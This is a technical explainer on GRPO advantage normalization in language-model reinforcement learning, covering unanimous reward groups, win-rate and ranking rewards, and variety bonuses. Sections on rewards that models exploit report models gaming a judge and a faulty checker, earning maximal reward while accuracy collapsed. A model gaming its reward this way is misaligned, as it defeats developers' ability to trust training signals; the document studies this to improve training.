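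### A recommender with fractional rewards

In another study, the worst case appeared in one model but not in another. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer Reddit requests for film recommendations. On average, about five people had replied to each request, usually with different films. The model wrote eight lists of 20 titles for each request, and the researchers standardized the rewards separately at each position in the list.

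One possible reward for a title is the share of people who suggested it, so a film named by one of 40 people earns 0.025. Suppose that only one of the eight lists has a suggested title at some position. That list gets an advantage of about +2.5 and the others about −0.35, whether one person named the title or all 40 did. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore use a multiplier up to 40 times larger for a title one person named than for a title everyone named. A reward of 1 for any title that somebody suggested avoids the problem, because the multipliers for different groups of eight then differ by a factor of at most 1.51.

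Li and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B with the averaged reward, dividing by each group's standard deviation. Training broke down after about 850 steps. The model's KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47, and its answers grew from 150 to more than 400 tokens. A run that divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch kept improving past that point, although its KL divergence also spiked at times.

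Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-2B with the averaged reward and the same division, adding a length control that kept the lists near 20 titles. In three runs, the model did about as well as with the all-or-nothing reward. The average difference in recall, the share of people's suggestions that the model's list included, was −0.08 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to +0.29. Two runs stayed stable. In the third, the KL divergence jumped to 392 at step 1,800 and returned to about 0.4, and they evaluated a version saved before the jump.

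Dividing by each group's standard deviation even appeared to help. In the runs with the first random seed, recall was 22.53% with this method and 21.95% when the program used the whole batch's standard deviation. Li and colleagues conclude that the fortyfold amplification is a worst case rather than typical. The second experiment changed both the model and the length control, so it is unclear which prevented the breakdown.

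Amplification may have done so little harm here because the division exaggerated weak evidence that mostly pointed in the right direction. A title that one person suggested is usually a better recommendation than one that nobody suggested. In the Dark Room study, by contrast, a failed agent that predicted its surroundings well was no closer to completing its task.

The amplification still did harm in one setup, where requests with many replies came up more often in training. In those requests, a single vote is the smallest fraction and the division can amplify it most. When Li and colleagues used the same fixed divisor for every group, recall on the validation data rose from 23.5% with one person's suggestions to 24.9% with an average over everyone's. When they divided by each group's own standard deviation instead, averaging no longer helped, and recall fell from 24.0% to 23.7%.

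## When every answer in a group gets the same reward

Dividing by a tiny standard deviation can magnify a trivial difference, but it has no effect when there is no difference at all. If every answer in a group earns the same reward r, the group's mean is also r, and each advantage is

(r − r) / (0 + ε) = 0

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, each gets an advantage of zero, whatever that reward is. A group of eight excellent answers is therefore treated the same as a group of eight terrible ones, and neither contributes to the reward part of the update. Mean-centered and leave-one-out advantages are also zero. A critic can give a different result because its prediction isn't computed from the group's rewards. If it predicts 0.6 and all eight answers earn 1, each gets an advantage of +0.4.

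When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the advantages can't show which answers were better, as they do in a mixed group. The only information in the rewards is their level, which GRPO subtracts.

### How often groups are unanimous

Suppose a checker returns 1 or 0, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The model writes the answers independently, so all G of them are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a unanimous group is the sum:

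p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | almost 0 |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Bay and Yearick averaged this formula over the success rates of the problems in Big-Math. They found that 59% of groups of four would be unanimous, as would 44% of groups of eight and even 17% of groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula fits well.

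They also found that 11.2% of the problems were solved either never or every time in 64 attempts, and concluded that no group size could produce a signal on them. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% goes unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time, and a much larger group would sometimes contain a correct answer.

### How the share changes during training

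In many runs, the share of unanimous groups grows as the model learns to solve problems every time. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 math problems in groups of eight. The share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. The average training reward leveled off between 55% and 62%, so some of the unanimous groups must have been all wrong. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 16,882 training steps on another set of math problems, also with groups of eight. The share of unanimous groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

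The share of unanimous groups can also start high and fall. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that these groups made up between 30% and 99% of a batch in two runs. Their larger model at first solved fewer than 5% of its problems, so nearly all of its early groups contained only wrong answers.

### What zero advantages leave uncorrected

The mean-centered update still points toward higher expected reward when averaged over all groups, including those whose answers all get the same reward. The model's behavior on a prompt can still change when every advantage is zero, because updates from other prompts change the same parameters, and so does the KL penalty if the developers use one.

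Suppose the model solves a problem every time, and updates from other problems then lower its success rate to 97%. About 22% of groups of eight now contain at least one wrong answer, and training favors the correct answers in those groups. So when a good behavior that the reward measures starts to decline, training partly counteracts the decline, as long as the program keeps sampling the prompt.

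If all eight answers in a group make the same mistake, training has no better answer to favor, even if the mistake lowers every reward and the log shows an average reward of zero. Training can't correct the mistake until the model happens to write a better answer.

The checker may also be unable to detect the fault. If it checks only the final result, a careful proof and a lucky guess get the same reward, so a group of all-correct answers gives the model no signal to keep good reasoning or remove bad reasoning. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to label the steps in each answer. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on final-answer correctness alone. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 40.5% to 55.8%, and average answer length grew from 5,727 to 6,936 tokens, but the first error moved from 67% to 61% of the way through an answer. In a run with other training problems,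 the position of the first error hardly changed. The share of useful steps rose in both runs. The study therefore shows that accuracy can rise while one measure of reasoning quality worsens, but not that reasoning generally gets worse.

When developers use a KL penalty, it is the only part of the objective that still affects the update when every answer in a group gets the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 190 math problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. In that test, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update. Because the penalty pulls the model toward the reference model, it works against a shared fault that the model picked up during training, but also against a skill that it learned there.

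### Rewards that run out and rewards that models exploit

In one of the two training failures that Tan and colleagues describe, a checker was the only source of reward. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. They blame the drop on "signal exhaustion", the growing share of groups whose answers all get the same reward.

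A shortage of mixed groups explains why accuracy would stop rising, but groups with identical rewards produce no update, so they can't lower it. The run had no KL penalty, so the decline must have come from updates on the remaining mixed groups. Possible causes are interference between problems, noisier updates from fewer groups, and overfitting, since the model had seen each problem about five times by step 750. Comparing the last checkpoint with the best of many also makes the fall look somewhat larger than it was.

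The other failure occurred when the only reward was a judge model's grade for the reasoning. The grade was 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for minor problems and 1 for fully correct work. Accuracy reached 44.0% in the first 300 steps, and then the answers grew much longer without getting better. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps as the reward climbed to its maximum. When the researchers gave the collapsed model a hard divisibility problem, all three of its answers began sensibly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about vectors and gave its solution instead.

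PAPO, their remedy, computes two advantages and adds them. The outcome advantage standardizes the checker's rewards over the whole group. The process advantage standardizes the judge's grades over the correct answers only, so a wrong answer can't gain from a flattering grade. Here is an example with four answers:

| Answer | Judge's grade | Outcome advantage | Process advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
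| Correct | 1 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.28 |
| Correct | 1 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.28 |
| Correct | 0.5 | +0.58 | −1.41 | −0.84 |
| Wrong | none | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

If the fourth answer were also correct, with a grade of 0.5, all the outcome advantages would be zero, but the process advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the group would still produce an update.

With PAPO, the share of answers with zero advantage stayed near 44%, and OlympiadBench accuracy reached 51.3%. Across five models and six tests, PAPO beat the corresponding method without process advantages in 28 of 30 comparisons.

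However, the gain doesn't seem to come mainly from the all-correct groups. Tan and colleagues also tried multiplying the checker's reward by the judge's grade and standardizing the product once. In an all-correct group, this gives the same advantages as PAPO because every checker reward is 1, yet accuracy with this method peaked at only 46.7%. The two methods differ in mixed groups, where PAPO penalizes weak reasoning more heavily. In the table's example, the product would give the third answer an advantage of −0.30, compared with −0.84 under PAPO.

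Updating on meaningless differences was worse than not updating. When Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's grades with random ones, accuracy ended at 37.4% or 38.5%, depending on the number of grade levels, compared with 43.0% with the checker alone and 49.7% with PAPO in the matching runs. Rewarding length among correct answers helped briefly, but accuracy ended at 40.5%.

PAPO's advantages also don't reflect the absolute level of the rewards. If all the answers are correct and all get a grade of 0.5 for the same flaw, every advantage is zero again.

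### When every answer earns full reward for an exploit

The answers in a unanimous group can also all earn full reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. No published training study appears to have tracked unanimous groups while this happened, but two come close. In the run with only the judge's grades, the average reward reached 1.0, the highest possible grade, so practically every group must have been unanimous, yet accuracy on OlympiadBench was 2.4%. By then the advantages were nearly all zero and could barely correct the model, and the run had no KL penalty to pull it back.

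In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a language model with GRPO and a checker that accepted some wrong answers. The share of accepted answers rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct ones fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. If every prompt had the final acceptance rate, 95% of groups of eight would have the same reward for every answer. That percentage would be higher if the rate varied between prompts.

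Their theory describes how such an exploit spreads and then stays. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Under idealized training with exact gradients, the log-odds of q, log(q/(1 − q)), change at the rate

p(1 − p) · [ (s_W − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q · ‖s_W − s_C‖² ]

Here s_W, s_C and s_R are the directions of parameter change that make wrongly accepted, correct and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The last term is never negative and grows with q, so an exploit can speed up its own spread. The first term can add to this or counteract it. But the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.21 at the initial acceptance rate to 0.006 at the final one. The exploit spreads while groups contain both accepted and rejected answers. Once nearly every answer is accepted, the reward has little effect on the exploit in either direction.

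A critic or a fixed threshold would use the same faulty rewards, and a method that reinforced every all-accepted group could entrench the exploit further. Moya and colleagues prove that a log containing only prompts, answers and the checker's verdicts looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so detecting the fault requires other evidence of correctness, such as an audit of a sample of answers.

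### Discarding unanimous groups

Most research on unanimous groups is about wasted computation. Le and colleagues found that writing the answers took about half the time of a training step, and for a unanimous group that work produces no update. Training therefore takes more computation, but this doesn't in itself make the model worse. Only some of the proposed remedies restore information about the level of reward by treating eight correct answers differently from eight wrong ones.

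| Remedy | Eight correct answers | Eight wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | advantages of 0 | advantages of 0 |
| Discard the group and sample another prompt | no update | no update |
| Write more answers | 0 unless a wrong one appears | 0 unless a correct one appears |
| Compare the reasoning of correct answers | positive and negative, averaging 0 | advantages of 0 |
| Set the sign by the outcome | positive advantages | negative advantages |

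*DAPO* (2025), a report on a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced the best-known way of discarding groups. Its "dynamic sampling" keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer. It continues sampling until the batch is full, so that the number of useful groups stays constant and the updates are less noisy. Adding dynamic sampling to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model raised its score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42% to 50%. The developers had already added several other changes in sequence, so the gain may depend on those.

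Le and colleagues got less favorable results with an eight-billion-parameter model. When limited to as many answers as GRPO, dynamic sampling scored 12.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.3% for GRPO. With the same number of updates, which took three to five times as many answers, it scored 27.1%. Dynamic sampling gets more out of each update but has to generate answers that it then discards. Keeping only mixed groups also biases the advantages, because the zeros from unanimous groups no longer balance the errors in the others.

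Another approach predicts which prompts will produce unanimous groups, so that the model doesn't have to generate answers to them. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained models to call software tools and found that only about 20% of prompts produced a useful signal. They skipped prompts that the model had recently answered correctly every time, and updated on only the most contrasting answers to the rest. With both changes, the models reached the same performance 1.7 times faster on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times faster on multi-turn tasks.

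Skipping prompts makes drift harder to detect, because a prompt that the program doesn't sample produces neither an update nor a log entry. Liu and colleagues consider the risk small. When all the answers to a prompt were correct in one pass through the data, the probability that they were all correct in the next was above 0.8 on single-turn tasks and above 0.9 on multi-turn tasks. The model didn't necessarily forget anything in the remaining cases, since even a model with a constant success rate of 97% gets eight out of eight answers right only 78% of the time.

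### Restoring the sign of the outcome

Le and colleagues' own method, RL-ZVP, gives positive advantages to all-correct groups and negative ones to all-wrong groups. The size of the advantage depends on the entropy H of each token, which measures how uncertain the model was when choosing it:

- In an all-correct group, the advantage is α · H.
- In an all-wrong group, it is −α · (H_max − H), where H_max is the highest entropy in that answer.

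Uncertain tokens often mark points where the reasoning could branch, so the method reinforces them most after a success and penalizes them least after a failure. Average accuracy on six math tests was higher than with GRPO, by 2.8 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Restoring the level of reward doesn't explain this gain by itself. On three of the tests, the smaller model averaged 46.8% with GRPO and 49.9% with RL-ZVP, but only 46.9% when every answer in a unanimous group got a fixed +1 or −1. These values may have been too large, since RL-ZVP was also sensitive to size and lost its gain when α was 0.05 or 0.30 instead of 0.10.

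A short calculation suggests another reason. Suppose that every answer gets an advantage of +c in an all-correct group and −c in an all-wrong one. On average, this adds

c · (p^(G−1) + (1 − p)^(G−1)) · ∇p

to the update, where ∇p is the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The update for a prompt keeps its direction, and only its length changes. For groups of eight and a success rate of 5%, the added multiplier is 0.70c, compared with about 2.5 in ordinary GRPO. If every answer the model could give is wrong, ∇p is zero and the addition averages out to nothing. Penalizing all the wrong answers then only shifts probability from some of them to others, so even a fixed standard can't remove a fault that the model has no chance of avoiding.

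Later tests of RL-ZVP found smaller benefits. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports gains of 0.1 to 0.3 points over a GRPO pipeline in six comparisons with two small models. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that entropy is a poor guide to whether a token is correct. When training used only unanimous groups, the paper's alternative signal did 3.2% better on average than RL-ZVP.

### Making mixed groups more likely

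Larger groups help when success is possible but rare, and make no difference when the success rate is exactly zero. At a success rate of 5%, the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward falls from 66% with 8 answers per group to 4% with 64, but generating the answers takes eight times as much compute. The advantages in the additional mixed groups are still relative, so they carry no more information about absolute quality than before.

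Developers can instead make a hard problem easier to get partly right. Liu and colleagues, who had measured the position of the first error, broke hard problems into sub-questions with known answers and gave credit for each correct step in order. In a group with no fully correct answer, some answers then get higher rewards than others. This raised average accuracy to 65.9%, from 55.8% with ordinary GRPO. A second stage graded the reasoning of correct answers, which improved the reasoning with little further change in accuracy. The first error moved from 64% to 70% of the way through, and the average length fell from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens.

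Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, restarted failed problems from promising partial solutions. On its own, this raised a small model's average accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.2 points. They also gave correct answers a bonus for differing from earlier ones. They added the bonus after standardizing, so an all-correct group can have positive advantages while an all-wrong group stays at zero. With both changes, average accuracy rose from 47.1% to 52.0%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. Most of the accuracy gain came from the bonus, but the bonus rewards variety as well as success, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from treating all-correct groups differently from all-wrong ones.

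## When the reward itself is a comparison within the group

A judge model that ranks the answers to a prompt can tell them apart even when a checker would give them all the same reward, so ranking is one way to get an update from every group. Pref-GRPO, for example, rewards each image by its win rate against the other images in its group. But win rates and rankings only measure quality relative to the group, so a developer can't see from the log whether outputs are getting worse overall. With ordinary rewards, the log still shows such a decline, even though standardization removes the absolute level from the update.

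### Why the logged reward stays flat

A group of G answers contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs. Each comparison produces one win, or half a win for each side if the judge calls a tie. Each answer takes part in G − 1 comparisons, so the average win rate in the group is

(1/G) · [G(G − 1)/2] / (G − 1) = 1/2

The average reward stays at one half throughout training, however good the answers are, much as the total score on a forced-choice questionnaire is the same for everyone. A ranking that gives 1 to the best answer, 0 to the worst and evenly spaced values to the rest also averages one half.

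Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained a model to write research reports using knockout tournaments. In the simplest version, eight reports compete in pairs, and each winner earns a point and advances. The champion gets three points, the runner-up two, the losing semifinalists one each and the other four none. The program then rescales the points so that the best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which makes the average 7/24, or about 0.29, in every group. Reports can also earn a separate point for correct format, which doesn't depend on how they compare with the others. Yang and colleagues warn that the tournament reward is not a reliable sign of convergence, and they measure progress on a separate test.

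### When winning comparisons means getting better

The average win rate is always one half, so subtracting it just subtracts a constant. The update favors answers that would win more than half of their comparisons with the current model's other answers. Whether this improves the model depends on the judge's preferences.

Suppose every answer y has a quality q(y) between 0 and 1, and the judge prefers y to y′ with probability

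1/2 + (q(y) − q(y′))/2

Against answers sampled from the current model, y has an average win rate of 1/2 + (q(y) − q̄)/2, where q̄ is the model's average quality. Subtracting 1/2 leaves half of the ordinary mean-centered advantage. So, as with ordinary rewards, small steps raise the average quality, while the logged reward stays at 0.5. Under any other rule by which better answers win more often, a better answer still has a higher expected win rate against any mix of opponents, but a single step may not raise the average quality.

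Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a model can give three answers, with qualities of 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. The judge correctly prefers A to B and B to C, but mistakenly prefers C to A, perhaps because C is more flattering. If identical answers tie, the win rates depend on how often the model gives each answer:

| Stage | Shares of A, B, C | Win rates of A, B, C | Average win rate | Average quality |
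|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

At the first stage A is common, so C wins most of its comparisons and training makes C more likely. Once C is common, B does best, and once B is common, A does best. With very small steps and no KL penalty, the model passes through the three stages and returns to the first. Between the first and second stages its average quality falls by a third, even though the judge is wrong about only one pair in three and the answer with the highest win rate gains the most probability.

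Because the model returns to its starting point, no single quantity can rise at every step. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that when one answer gains exactly what another loses, the resulting update is usually not the gradient of any objective.

Judge models do have cyclic preferences. *ELSPR* (2025) cites studies that found many, even in GPT-4. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o had fewer than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Asking a judge to reason before comparing two answers made its verdicts more accurate but also more cyclic. These studies tested judges outside training, so they don't show how often a judge's cyclic preferences make a model circle during training, as in the example.

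### Groups of two

Ordinary GRPO also becomes a pure comparison when groups contain two answers, because the standardized advantages are then always +1 and −1. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) worked out which models further GRPO training would leave unchanged. For groups of two, they found that the reward part of the objective matches that of Nash learning from human feedback, a method designed for pairwise preferences, apart from irrelevant constants.

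In general, they found that a stable model gives answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (P(y) − P̄)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, P(y) is the answer's expected standardized advantage, P̄ is the average of P over the model's answers, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A question with two possible answers has an explicit solution. Suppose the reference model gives the better answer 10% of the time and β is 0.04, the value that Shao and colleagues used. Their formulas then give these probabilities for the better answer:

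| Rewards of the two answers | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups | No division, standard KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 96.4% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.501 and 0.500 | 96.4% | 99.9% | 10.2% |

The last column is for the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which weighs the size of the reward difference against a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A model trained with GRPO almost always gives the better answer, even if it is better by only 0.001. Noise in the rewards weakens this preference. If the better answer gets the higher reward in only 60% of pairs, a model trained with groups of two gives that answer 82% of the time.

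Vojnovic and Yun treat each question separately and ignore clipping. They also describe only where training could stop, and it may not get there. In the three-answer cycle, a model that gives each answer a third of the time is stable, but without a KL penalty, training circles around that point.

### Bonuses for being different

A reward function may encourage variety by adding a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group or subtracting a penalty for repeating them. The baseline argument then fails because each answer also changes the rewards of the others.

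Gao and colleagues calculated what subtracting the group mean does in this case. For an answer y, let own(y) be the reward it can expect for itself, and let ext(y) be the total reward its G − 1 groupmates can expect when y is in the group. To raise the group's average reward, training should multiply ∇ log π(y) by

own(y) + ext(y)

On average, however, mean-centered GRPO multiplies it by

own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1)

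apart from a constant factor that only changes the step size.

The proof follows one answer, y₁, through the update. Its advantage is proportional to its own reward minus the average reward of its groupmates. Its own reward contributes own(y₁). With ordinary rewards, the subtracted term cancels on average, like any other baseline. When the groupmates' rewards depend on y₁, their expected total is ext(y₁), and subtracting their average gives ext(y₁) a weight of −1/(G − 1). The gradient of the group's average reward instead multiplies ∇ log π(y₁) by the sum of all the answers' rewards, so ext(y₁) has a weight of +1.

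GRPO therefore favors answers that lower the rewards of others in their group over answers that raise them. Gao and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum tournament. If each answer's payoff is its reward minus the average reward of the others, the payoffs in a group add up to zero, so an answer can gain by raising its own reward or by lowering the others' rewards.

A group of two shows the problem most clearly. If both answers get the same bonus for differing from each other, the bonus cancels when the program subtracts the mean. Two different good answers get advantages of zero, and so do two copies of one good answer. For a bonus based on pairs of answers, GRPO keeps this fraction of the intended weight:

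(G − 2) / (2(G − 1))

That is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it is always below 1/2.

A developer can compensate by tripling the bonus in groups of four or multiplying it by 7/3 in groups of eight, but no multiplier works in groups of two. Some published methods multiply an answer's quality by its distance from the others, and no multiplier fully corrects that kind of reward.

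### Team-GRPO

The correction proposed by Gao and colleagues, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit for what it adds to the group. Its advantage is

A = R(group) − G/(G − 1) · R(group without the answer)

where R is the total reward, recalculated as if the remaining answers were the whole group. The second term doesn't depend on the answer in question, so it cancels on average like any other valid baseline. In groups of two, only one answer remains after the removal and it has nothing to differ from, so the method estimates a baseline from that answer and the rest of the batch.

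Team-GRPO corrects for one answer's effect on another's reward but doesn't restore the reward's absolute level. For ordinary rewards, the formula reduces to the leave-one-out advantage, and adding a constant to every reward still changes nothing. Team-GRPO is also unsuitable for win rates because a group's average win rate can't be improved, unlike its average variety. In a group of G ≥ 3 answers, the total win rate is G/2 with a given answer and (G − 1)/2 without it, so every advantage is zero.

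### Matching human opinion

Gao and colleagues tested both methods on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. If 45% of people there chose the first option, the model should choose it 45% of the time. The reward for an answer was twice the share of people who chose it, minus the share of other answers in its group that matched it.

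The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares. These are the results after 200 training steps, on 510 questions that were not in the training data:

| Method | Groups of two | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | 0.508 | 0.207 | not run |
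| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

The untrained model's error was 0.197, so GRPO with groups of two made the model much worse on a fixed scale. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's answers were the same. The theory predicts this because, in a group of two, the penalty for repetition cancels and only the popularity of each answer remains, so the model learns to give the most popular answer every time.

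Larger groups reduced the error but didn't remove the bias. If people's opinions are split 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, GRPO with groups of four should settle at 72.5%, 27.5%, 0% and 0%. Training without a group baseline reached an error of 0.131, lower than GRPO's at every group size tested.

The decline would have been visible in the log, unlike a decline under win rates. The average reward on a question equals a constant minus the squared error, so raising that error from 0.197 to 0.491 lowers the average reward by 0.294. GRPO made the raw reward fall even though the reward function measured exactly what the researchers wanted.

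Dividing by the standard deviation couldn't help in groups of two, because the bonus had already canceled, and it made the result slightly worse in groups of four. In exact calculations for six kinds of group reward, division changed GRPO's result, measured as a percentage of Team-GRPO's, by at most nine percentage points, and it never closed the gap between the two methods where there was one. GRPO matched Team-GRPO for some rewards, such as one unit split among the correct answers in a group.

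### Variety in open-ended answers

The second experiment used NoveltyBench, which collects ten answers to each open-ended prompt, counts how many are really different, and computes a utility score by adding up the quality of the new ones. The training reward multiplied an answer's quality by a bonus for its distance from the other answers in its group. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Utility | Different answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
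|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

With groups of two, GRPO reduced variety and utility. When asked for a random prime below 50, the trained model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts. Increasing the weight of the distance bonus made the training answers more alike, because the bonus multiplied the difference in quality most when the two answers were far apart.

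But GRPO's first answers were the best. Someone who asks once and reads one answer would be better off with the GRPO model, so this is a failure only if the goal is variety. A separate judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also rated GRPO's first answers higher than Team-GRPO's and its sets of ten lower.

### The case for ranking

Supporters of ranking argue that absolute scores are less reliable than they seem. Reward models learn from pairs of answers, so they may rank answers correctly without accurately measuring how much better one is than another. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps only the order of the scores. The best answer gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them.

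On summarization with an eight-billion-parameter model, this method reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. A judge model preferred its answers at that step to those of the finished GRPO model 52% of the time. Part of the speed may come from larger updates, since the average squared advantage in groups of eight is 1.71 instead of 1. The method still uses a reward model's scores, so Choi and colleagues could track the average score during training, which they couldn't have done with a judge that only ranks answers.

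*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason for ranking, which is that checkers produce too many ties. In the paper's GRPO runs, the share of groups with both correct and wrong answers fell below 40%. Its method, RLRR, ranks correct answers above wrong ones, then shorter correct answers above longer ones, and uses a ranking model to order the rest. One version bases the reward only on rank, while the other adds a small bonus for rank to the checker's reward.

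| Test | GRPO | RLRR, rank only | RLRR, checker plus rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 53.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| Logic, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 12.5% | 18.8% | 24.8% |
| Math, 8-billion-parameter model | 62.9% | 64.1% | 65.9% |
| Logic, 8-billion-parameter model | 54.3% | 61.9% | 64.8% |

However, much of the gain doesn't seem to depend on judging quality. In another comparison on four math tests, GRPO averaged 36.3% and RLRR 38.0%. When Niu and colleagues shuffled the order within the correct answers and within the wrong ones, the average was still 37.5%.

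The explanation may be another rule in RLRR, which keeps the advantage of a correct answer at or above −0.001 and that of a wrong answer at or below +0.001. Four correct answers with evenly spaced ranks, for example, would have standardized advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The rule raises the last two almost to zero, so the group's average advantage is +0.45. For four wrong answers, the average is −0.45. RLRR's advantages therefore depend on the absolute level of success, because the rule uses the checker's judgment of whether each answer is correct.

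Ranking helps less on math when groups are larger. With groups of 16, GRPO and RLRR both averaged 55.4%, probably because more GRPO groups contain both correct and wrong answers at that size.

Writing tasks have no checker to measure absolute quality, so RLRR relies on rankings alone for them. Converting the scores of two reward models to ranks raised a small model's results on WritingBench, a writing test scored out of 100, from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. The result was 81.3 with the specially trained ranking model, so most of the improvement came from a better judge, as with Pref-GRPO.

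The research-report study contains stronger evidence that comparisons can work without a level. These are overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, where the untrained model scored 32.1:

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One absolute score from the judge | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Absolute scores on separate criteria | 42.8 | 41.2 |
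| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, range over ten settings | 41.2 to 52.3 | 46.0 to 55.1 |

Training on a single absolute score lost its entire gain in the second pass, while training on win rates kept improving. All these runs used standardized advantages, so the comparison is between ways of judging. The tournament results varied a lot with the number of repetitions, with no clear pattern, so the best setting's result may be partly luck. The test also used the same judge model as the training, which could favor habits that this particular judge rates highly.

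### Judges that score answers one at a time

A judge can learn from comparisons and still give each answer its own score. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained such a judge on pairs in which people had preferred one answer to the other. The judge assesses each answer separately, four times, writing a critique and a score each time. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it is higher than the rejected answer's average score, and a score for the rejected answer earns one if it is lower than the preferred answer's average.

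The finished judge scores each answer separately, so an answer's score doesn't depend on which others the model happened to write. The average score can then rise or fall over training, and a developer can log it. Separate scores also can't form a cycle in which one answer ranks above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

Scoring answers separately was almost as accurate as comparing them directly. When both judges had 32 billion parameters and the same training data, the separate-scoring judge picked the better answer in 77.1% of cases on two tests, compared with 77.7% for the judge that compared answers. For groups of eight answers, separate scoring needed eight evaluations per prompt, whereas one established pairwise method needed 32 comparisons. Song and colleagues then used the separate-scoring judge to train a seven-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy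 on part of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. Accuracy reached 56.6% when they averaged four scores per answer.

The judge was also trained with GRPO, and training collapsed in one version, where the reward grew with the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The scores kept spreading apart even after they were in the right order, and Song and colleagues suspect that standardizing rewards within each group reinforced the spread.

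### Combining levels and comparisons

Some tasks are cyclic, so no absolute score can describe progress on them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, built a small example where an agent must move clockwise around a ring. If each position had a fixed score that rose with every step forward, the starting point would need a higher score than itself after one lap. An agent trained on scores for single positions failed, while one trained on comparisons between positions learned the task.

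For harder tasks, they trained two reward models on the preferences of a vision-language model. One scored the agent's current view, and the other compared it with the view 16 steps earlier. The final reward averaged the two scores. In four Minecraft tasks, agents trained with this combination succeeded in 52% to 95% of attempts, compared with 29% to 53% for an earlier method that used only absolute scores. On six simpler tasks, both methods always succeeded.

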